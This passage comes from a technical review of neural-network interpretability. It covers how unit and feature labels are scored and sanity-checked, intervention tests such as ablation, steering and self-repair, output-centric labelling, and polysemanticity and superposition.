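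Oikarinen and colleagues ran both checks on real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on simulated units that were active on anywhere from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if it did so in more than 90% of cases in every test. Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible cut-offs). On real units, correlation fell in over 99% of cases in both checks. Recall never fell when the marks doubled, and precision fell in only 46% of cases when half of them were removed. The result for WPMI, the kind of measure that CLIP-Dissect and MILAN use to choose labels, depended on the settings.

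Correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on a mixture of top and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had done. Oikarinen's team used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the invented case, a random sample of 25 has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the ten wrong marks, so the doubled label would usually get the same score as the right one. In the simulation with units active on one input in 1,000, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. Adding random inputs therefore does little to correct the bias of top examples unless very many are added or the calculation weights each input to undo the uneven sampling.

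Errors in real labels are rarely random, so the team also replaced the random extra marks with those of the next broader category in WordNet. All five passing scores still detected the change almost every time. Some failing scores improved, probably because a broader category can add far more marks than doubling does. AUC, for example, detected the change in 52% of cases, up from 17%.

### Units whose concept is known

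A second test used units whose function was already known, such as the output unit for "zebra" or units that a designer had trained to represent a named concept. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one close to 0.

| Score | Average result |
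|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.67 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 0.66 |

F1 and IoU share a row because they always rank labels in the same order. Scores that use the full range of activations did somewhat better than scores that first reduce activations to active or inactive. Precision came close to F1 here despite failing the missing labels test. One likely reason is that most of the wrong candidates were entirely different concepts, such as "teapot" for the zebra unit, which get low precision. The test is therefore a weaker check of whether a score can rule out near misses. The paper also warns that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

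Cosine similarity depends on the unit's average activation, a flaw that neither test reveals. Suppose a unit's activations on four inputs are (3, 0, 0, 0). The right label, (1, 0, 0, 0), gets a similarity of 1, and a label that marks every input gets 0.5. Adding 3 to every activation gives (6, 3, 3, 3). The right label now gets 0.76, and the label that marks every input gets 0.94. The next layer could cancel the added constant and leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so the label should not depend on it. When the team added 1 to all the activations in one network, cosine similarity's result on the known-unit test fell to below 0.05. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first, and it seems the best default of the five.

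### Highly scored labels that failed

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already found problems with testing labels on a mixture of top and random excerpts in 2023. It looked for two kinds of mistake in 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8 in the explain-then-simulate loop. To find cases where the concept was present but the neuron inactive, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each into a sentence. To find cases where the neuron was active but the concept absent, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

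The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56 (using the same convention as NeuronEval). A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One labelled as responding to four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Labels that the researchers paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real labels contained some information. But the original score did not predict which of the real labels were better, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is limited evidence against the score, because every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be weak.

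The researchers explain the gap with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts in the original test would reveal the mistake only about 0.5% of the time.

The researchers' own test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero as active, so a label that described only a neuron's strong activations would lose recall on the weak ones. That is a reasonable standard for labels meant to explain ordinary predictions, but GPT-4's labels were written to meet a different one. The researchers also had to use some judgement in deciding what a label covers. For instance, it is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they chose to include both.

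### Testing with generated images

For images, an image generator can supply examples of a concept that no annotated dataset contains. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label in three steps:

1. An image generator makes a set of pictures from the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of natural photographs, and the method averages the unit's activation map over each image.
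3. A score compares the two groups of activations.

One score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference between the unit's average activations on the generated pictures and on the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the control photographs.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the correct class names had an average probability of 0.98 and random class names had 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Generated pictures activated the output units slightly more than natural photographs of the same class, but the two ranges largely overlapped. In a comparison of existing labelling methods on hidden units, labels were generally less accurate for lower layers than for higher ones.

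This check compares correct labels with unrelated ones, which is much easier than telling a correct label from one that is slightly too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs and its label is "dalmatian", generated dalmatians will activate it strongly. The control set may contain some other dogs, but they are too few to matter, and the label gets nearly full marks. Oikarinen and colleagues found that both of CoSy's scores fail the missing labels test for this reason. (CoSy's probability is the AUC with the roles of concept and activation swapped, so it errs towards narrow labels where the ordinary AUC errs towards broad ones.)

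Replacing the score with IoU would not solve the problem. The method counts every control photograph as lacking the concept without checking, so its concept vector misses some photographs that contain it. IoU is stricter and would penalise correct labels for those omissions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to measure precision and measuring recall on real inputs that activate the unit, which is roughly how the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL calculated its F1. Another option is to have a separate model look for the concept in every image, including the controls.

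### How far a good match could be luck

Even a reliable score is only an estimate from a limited set of inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far the estimate could be from the true value. Their result requires a finite list of candidate labels and probing inputs drawn independently from the population that the label is meant to describe. For accuracy, the estimates for all |C| candidates on n inputs are then within

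r = √( log(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

of their true values, with probability at least 1 − δ. The label with the highest estimate is at most 2r worse than the best label on the list.

With 1,000 candidates, 50,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.010. The number of candidates affects r only through a logarithm, so using 20,000 candidates would raise r to just 0.012. Halving r takes four times as many inputs.

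The margin is much wider for scores that are calculated from only a small share of the inputs. For IoU, n counts only the inputs that activate the unit or contain the concept. If 500 of the 50,000 do, r rises to about 0.10, so the chosen label could have an IoU 0.21 below that of the best label. Many labels from Network Dissection have an IoU lower than 0.21, so the guarantee is almost useless for an individual unit, although typical errors should be smaller than this worst case.

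Accuracy is a poor test of labels for rarely active units, even though Yan and colleagues found in simulations that it converges on its true value fastest. When a unit is rarely active, accuracy is easy to estimate because it is close to 1 for almost any label that marks few inputs, including wrong ones. For the invented unit that was active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, doubling the number of inputs marked lowers accuracy by 0.001, well within the margin of 0.023 for 1,000 candidates and 10,000 inputs.

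Yan and colleagues also measured whether a unit keeps its label when the probing data change. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking images at random and allowing repeats, and labelled the unit with each. The table gives the average share of runs that produced a unit's most frequent label:

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
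| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

A single label therefore often leaves out several close competitors. The researchers propose reporting a set of labels instead, adding the most frequent first until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, covering 90% of runs took about two labels from Network Dissection or three from CLIP-Dissect.

They also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. It depends on p, the chance that a single run picks a wrong label. For a set that covers exactly 95 of 100 runs, the limit is 95% if p is 2%, but only 44% if p is 5%. The result assumes that the right label is on the list and that its true score beats every other label's by some fixed gap. p depends on that gap, which nobody knows for a real hidden unit. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse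 the same original images. A concept missing from those images is missing from every run, so every run can give the same wrong label.

### Random units and shuffled labels

A label's score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a baseline that should fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every explanation as a statistical hypothesis and testing whether random computation could have produced an equally good one. It also says that researchers should report which random baseline they used, because different baselines are suited to different questions.

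One baseline is a random direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most activated a unit or direction. They found one for 80% of 25 single units and 82% of 33 random directions, but for only 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. So the sentences that most activate a random direction do have something in common, but finding that pattern is not evidence that the direction is special to the model.

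Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested automatic labels. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder determines when each feature is active, and a decoder gives each feature a direction. The team trained ordinary autoencoders on the activations of language models, and also trained versions in which part of the autoencoder had to stay at or near its random starting values. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 features from up to 15 top excerpts. A second copy read the label and predicted which of 100 new excerpts activated the feature. Half of the excerpts activated it, at varying strengths.

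In one popular autoencoder design, labels were right 90% of the time on average for ordinary features and 88% for features whose directions had to stay close to random ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

The labels could still be true despite their result, because the near-random version had a trained encoder. It could therefore learn when to activate each feature, which is all that the labels describe. The directions also had more freedom than "near-random" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the starting one. When the team fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of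 the features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time, so the test was sensitive to random activation patterns.

Some scores separate trained from untrained features more clearly than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations on two annotated image collections. The untrained autoencoder and the random activations scored almost zero on a measure called TAPAScore, but the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another measure, CKNNA.

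Shuffling the labels among units is a different baseline, which tests whether the score depends on the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows why this matters for fuzzing, a popular test in which a language model reads a label and an excerpt with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In stored test runs from Neuronpedia, excerpts that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. The averages differed because the software marked only strongly active tokens in the activating excerpts, but also counted weakly active tokens when choosing how many to mark in the others.

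A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of excerpt), compared with 83.8% for the language models given the labels. Chen had supplied the rule with the number of marks in the non-activating excerpts. A version without this information was still more accurate than the language models on 500 new features (90.2% compared with 84.4%).

The language models do not seem to have exploited the shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the test so that counting marks was useless, the accuracy of the only original scorer still available hardly changed. An accuracy of 84% on the original test is still not meaningful by itself, because a method can exceed it without any label. This does not show that published comparisons between labelling methods are wrong.

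Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every rule that ignores labels and the score with a shuffled label does not. Some tests can meet this standard. On excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.33 when given the right label and 0.01 when given a shuffled one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.02. Chen also cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoder features from a language model with random weights score nearly as well as those from a trained one. Shuffling labels wouldn't reveal this problem, since a label can correctly describe when a unit in a model with random weights is active.

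### What a passing score leaves open

All these scores depend only on the activation vector and the concept vector, so they can't distinguish two concepts that mark the same inputs. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the images with opacity in the probing dataset were exactly the ones from that hospital, both labels would get the same score. Telling them apart would require different data or edited images. The concept vector can also be wrong, especially when it comes from a model such as CLIP.

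A good score also doesn't show that the unit affects the network's output. Testing that requires changing the unit. Nor is there an agreed threshold for a good enough label. The sanity checks identify scores that fall when a label gets worse, but they don't show whether a correlation of 0.5 is adequate for a medical audit, or whether it falls short of 1 because of noise or because the unit responds to a second concept.

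A score calculated over many inputs can also hide mistakes at the moderate activations that matter for explaining single predictions. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 10 on the 10 photographs of dogs in a set of 1,000, an activation of 1 on 30 photographs without dogs, and an activation of 0 on the rest. The label "dog" has a correlation of 0.99 with the unit's activations, because the few large activations dominate the calculation. But 30 of the 40 photographs that activate the unit contain no dog. Someone who used the label to explain the prediction for one of those 30 would wrongly report that the network had responded to a dog, and could cite the high correlation as support. Reporting recall separately for weak, moderate and strong activations would expose the problem, but would require labelling many more inputs.

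## Testing a label by changing the unit

A label can describe a unit's inputs correctly and still mislead about how the unit affects the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and makes a language model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". The label "cats" would wrongly lead a reader to expect the feature to make the model write about cats. To test a unit's effect, researchers change its activation, let the later layers run as usual and compare the outputs.

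### What to change the activation to

| Intervention | New activation | What a changed output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The network needed the unit on these inputs |
| Mean replacement | The unit's average over a set of inputs | The network used whatever varied in the unit across that set |
| Resampling | The unit's value on another input | The same, but with a value that really occurs |
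| Activation increase (steering) | A higher value than the input produced | The unit can cause the effect in this context |

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on some distribution of inputs, while steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. Neither result implies the other.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that it is arbitrary, since a unit's normal resting value may not be zero. Mean replacement usually keeps the network closer to its normal state, but the mean may be a value the unit never takes. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later unit outputs only the amount above 6. Mean replacement always supplies 5, so the later unit outputs 0. Resampling supplies 0 or 10, so the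 later unit outputs 0 or 4, averaging 2.

The choice of replacement value can decide the result. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that replacing units with their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in language models where zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

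### Removing units from a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* describes ablations in the VGG-16 scene classifier that the researchers had already labelled. They set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time and without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell a given class from all the others. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units in groups:

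| Units set to zero | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing gives 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on different ones, so the units did not just happen to look important in one sample.

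This is strong evidence that each class depends on a small group of units, but weaker evidence about labels, because the researchers picked the units by their effect and read the labels afterwards. The results show that important units can have sensible labels, but not that a unit labelled "snow" will matter for classifying ski resorts.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

The same researchers did choose units by label when they studied an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. They labelled its units by comparing each activation map with the objects in the finished picture. A label such as "tree" therefore already referred to the output, but the researchers had shown only a correlation until they changed the units.

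In a network that generates church scenes, researchers removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. About half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

They also forced 20 "door" units to a high activation at chosen places in the picture. This added doors to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to trees or the sky. So the label "door" correctly describes the units' effect only in a suitable context. *GAN Dissection* (2018) found a similar limit on removal. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but the same treatment only shrank the tables and chairs. The paper suggests that the generator had learned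 to treat chairs as essential to a conference room.

### Why selective units can look unimportant

Morcos and colleagues had reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion about single units. They gave each unit a class selectivity score,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 4 / 8, or 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's overall error grew.

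If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have hurt performance most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading.

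Both results can be true because the two experiments measured different kinds of damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* shows this with a unit for beds in a scene classifier. Removing the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so removing a specialised unit has little effect on overall accuracy even when a few classes depend on it heavily.

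For more than half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger maximum drop on a single class. With 365 classes, the largest drop will look large partly by chance, but the researchers also removed random directions and found smaller maximum drops.

They also tested whether a unit's match with human concepts could predict its effect. A simple classifier took each unit's IoU scores for all the concepts and predicted which class removing the unit would harm most. On units from two networks that it had not seen in training, it was right 39% of the time. That is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, so concept scores carry some information about effects.

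Morcos and colleagues had noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds, and that their result might not extend to features. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos later penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need to learn it. However, a trained network that has a "bed" unit may still depend on that unit.

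### Backup units

Ablating a unit may change nothing even when the model uses that unit, because other units may carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with a readable unit that separates function words from content words. Ablating the unit's readout barely changed the next-token predictions. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the feature over many units, and recommends removing the whole direction instead. Redundancy may also have contributed to the tiny effect in Gu and Tresp's single-neuron test and to the weak results of pruning the skin-cancer model.

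Later parts of a network can also compensate after the change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for attention heads, the parallel parts that make up an attention layer. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts have made up the other 0.3, so the ablation shows less than half of the head's direct contribution. Compensation occurred in models of several families and sizes. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so no fixed correction would work. Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, possibly accounted for 30% of it. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

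When one unit is removed, another can sometimes do its job, so some effects appear only when several units are removed together. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features in a small Qwen model. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three could reduce the same texts to sentence frames filled with placeholders. Suppressing all three also changed the activations more, so they compared it with changes of the same size in random directions. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with the random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions were changed, not only on the size of the change.

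### Activations that never occur naturally

Interventions can also produce an effect that the unit never has in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even copying a natural value can create an unnatural state. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted as a point, always lie within a distance of 1 from some centre for inputs of one class. One input lies 1 to the right of the centre and another lies 1 above it. Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives a point 1 to the right and 1 above, which is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. No input of that class produces this combination, although each value is normal by itself. Strong steering can push activations much further from their normal range, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature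 values by up to 15.

Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use, because the intervention can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models. The usual check measures how far the changed activations are from natural ones, but on a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway.

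This may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their natural range. The rate was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only for a trained intervention that the researchers had deliberately kept away from the direction the model normally uses. Their check can't reliably detect unnatural combinations in which every unit stays within its natural range.

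### Labels for what a unit promotes

Researchers also use interventions to write labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed why this was needed. It intervened on GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored highly in the explain-then-simulate loop, and found no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in the model's use of the concepts in their labels.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to label a unit by the tokens it promotes. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction v by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

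w = U · LayerNorm(v).

In VocabProj, the highest entries of w correspond to the tokens that the unit would promote if it acted on the output directly. TokenChange raises the unit's activation on 32 random text passages and records which token scores change most. In both methods, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label. VocabProj needs only one multiplication but, unlike TokenChange, ignores the layers between the unit and the output.

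Two tests checked the labels against the unit's inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the unit according to its label. For the output test, a judge model compared texts produced by steering the unit with texts produced by steering two random units, and had to pick the ones that matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right for 49% of labels based on top inputs, 57% of VocabProj labels and 55% of TokenChange labels. The best combinations of input and output evidence reached about 66%. Combining the two kinds of evidence also improved results on the input test for these features.

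The two kinds of label often differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input label with the VocabProj label for 100 features by hand:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| Output label is a broader version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Liu and colleagues found that the input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of features with reliable labels for both. One feature, for example, was active on text about business competition and promoted the concept of war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war". The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

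Output labels are also limited, because they can describe only what tokens can express. They don't work well for features that track a word's position, for example.

### Choosing features that steer

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that features in early layers of Gemma-2 mostly reflect the tokens that activate them, while features in late layers mostly make particular tokens more likely in the output. Few features did both. One early feature responded to the word "primary". Steering it weakly had no effect, and steering it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from that word. Steering a late feature for "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair.

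They filtered out features with little effect on the output and reported steering two to three times better than earlier results on AxBench, a public benchmark. Only part of this gain came from the filter. Without it, their set-up already scored 0.29 in one layer and 0.39 in another, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the earlier results. The filter raised their scores to 0.55 and 0.47.

A steering test can confirm a label at one strength and contradict it at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the Qwen model disclaimed being a person in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly increasing the feature lowered this to 0%, although the label suggests it should rise. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of those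 answers were fully coherent.

In a May 2026 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner try to predict whether a feature will steer a model by looking at the later features it connects to. Their central example is a pair of features that both respond to "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing. The second feature was connected to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. It had seemed to have no effect only because the first question didn't involve colour codes.

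Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, each with one feature that steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the steering feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
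| Top examples and connected features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were barely better than guessing. Connections helped more than promoted tokens did, but ten groups are too few to establish how much more. The Anthropic team asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

### A joint test

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the input and output sides of a label together. Their input test requires at least 80% of prompts that fit the label to activate the feature, and at least 80% of near misses not to. If nine of ten prompts about cats activate a feature but three of ten about dogs and lions do too, the label "cats" fails. Their output test takes the total score increase of promoted tokens that fit the output label, subtracts the total decrease of suppressed tokens that fit it, and divides by the total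 increase of all promoted tokens. If promoted tokens gain 10 in total, those that fit the label gain 7, and suppressed tokens that fit it lose 1, the result is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6, above the pass mark of 0.5. They also use a language model to check whether the proposed link between the two sides makes sense.

Labels written and revised by an automated agent passed all the tests for 58% of features, and for 92% after the agent had learned from earlier successes. These rates are probably too high, because the agent could revise each label for up to ten rounds using the same scores. A stricter test would finalize each label before trying it on new inputs and new interventions.

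A good test would also check that the effect is specific. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that solves number puzzles. The researchers took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit, and replaced the activations of one cell's neurons with their averages. The probability of that cell's digit fell by 0.59 on average, while the score of the other cell's digit barely changed.

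A joint test of the "bed" label would check whether it predicts both when the unit is active and how changing the unit affects the network's output. The unit should respond to beds in ordinary photographs as well as in its top examples. Lowering its activation to values that occur naturally should reduce the score for "bedroom" when a bed is in view, but not the score for "waterfall". If the label predicts only when the unit is active, it still describes what the unit detects but does not explain the network's answer.

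## Units that respond to several unrelated concepts

Some units have no good single label because they respond to two or more things with no apparent connection. Researchers call these units polysemantic, and call a unit that responds to only one concept monosemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of polysemanticity, which also requires that changing the unit affect the model's behaviour for both concepts. Most of the evidence concerns only the inputs that activate a unit, so it doesn't show whether units meet this requirement.

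### Lipstick and wild boars

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for polysemantic units in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. For each of the layer's 2,048 units, they collected the 100 images that activated it most and cropped them to the area the unit responded to. One unit's crops showed lipsticks and wild boars. Another unit responded to printed letters and orcas, and a third to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

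One study estimated how common such units are by dividing each unit's image crops into two groups by visual similarity. For a few hundred units, each group was much more uniform than the whole set, which suggests that these units are polysemantic. The boundary between these and other units is vague, however, and three of five randomly chosen units also looked polysemantic.

Things that look unrelated can also share a feature that is easy to miss. One unit responded to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. If so, the unit is monosemantic and "triangle" is the right label. Any unit called polysemantic may therefore be responding to a single feature that nobody has noticed.

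### Three concepts in two units

The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 using very small networks. In this invented example, a layer with two units stores three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.87 | 0.5 |
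| Wild boar | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Train | 0 | −1 |

Each row is a direction of length one in a plane, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Unit 2 has the same activation for lipstick and wild boar, so it is polysemantic. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is −0.5 for every pair. For lipstick and wild boar, it is −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5 (before rounding).

The next layer can detect a concept by calculating the activation along its direction. If a photograph shows only lipstick, this gives 1 for lipstick and −0.5 for each of the other two. A nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero then removes the errors completely. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes this as silencing the interference. The trouble starts when concepts appear together:

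| Concepts in the photograph | Units 1 and 2 | Detected: lipstick, boar, train |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 0.87, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Lipstick and boar | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a photograph shows two of the three concepts, each appears at half its true strength. If it shows all three, their directions cancel out, and the layer has the same activations as for a photograph that shows none of them.

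This matters more when concepts often appear together. Suppose three concepts each appear independently in 1% of photographs. Of the photographs that show at least one of them, about 1% show two or more, so the layer is nearly always right. If each concept appeared in half of all photographs, that share would be 57%. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a model doesn't need to recover every concept exactly, as long as the errors are too small to harm its task. Frequent or safety-critical concepts may need directions with less interference from other concepts.

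*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the dimensions of a layer as a limited resource. Each concept can use up to one dimension, and together the concepts can't use more than the layer has. In the example above, three equally important concepts share two dimensions, so each gets two thirds of one. In the paper's models, many concepts instead got a full dimension or none, depending on how much they mattered to the task, so a shortage of units doesn't force every concept to share.

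### Mixing without a shortage of units

Concepts can end up sharing a unit even when the network has plenty of room to separate them, so a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random starting weights can make a constant fraction of concepts share neurons, even in a network with more neurons than concepts. As a rough analogy, if 100 concepts each picked one of 100 neurons at random, on average about 26 neurons would get two or more concepts and 37 would get none. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can then preserve these accidental pairings. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified models and observed it in trained ones.

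*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists two more possible causes. A network may represent concepts along directions that don't line up with its neurons, even where the nonlinear step favours alignment. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may also lead the network to store concepts redundantly across several units.

To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable concepts than it has units, and a list of polysemantic neurons is not enough to show this. Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The cause of polysemanticity matters in practice because a wider layer should help if the network has too few units for its concepts, but may not help if concepts came to share units by accident.

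### Effects on explanations

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs. Of these 100, 50 show lipstick and the other 50 show wild boars, and no other photograph in the set shows either. The label "lipstick" matches half of the unit's activity, so its IoU is 50 / 100, or 0.5, and its correlation with the unit's activity is 0.71. The label "wild boar" gets the same scores.

These scores don't show that the unit is polysemantic, because a unit that responds to all make-up would give "lipstick" the same scores if half of the photographs that activate it showed lipstick. The make-up unit needs the broader label "make-up", but no sensible broader label covers both lipstick and boars. Uneven mixtures are harder to notice. With 90 photographs of lipstick and 10 of boars, "lipstick" would have an IoU of 0.9 and look like an excellent label, although it would be wrong for every photograph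 of a boar.

If a unit responds to two unrelated concepts, averaging can produce a label that fits neither. If half of the crops that SemanticLens averages for a unit show lipstick and half show boars, the average lies between the two, and the text closest to it may describe something else.

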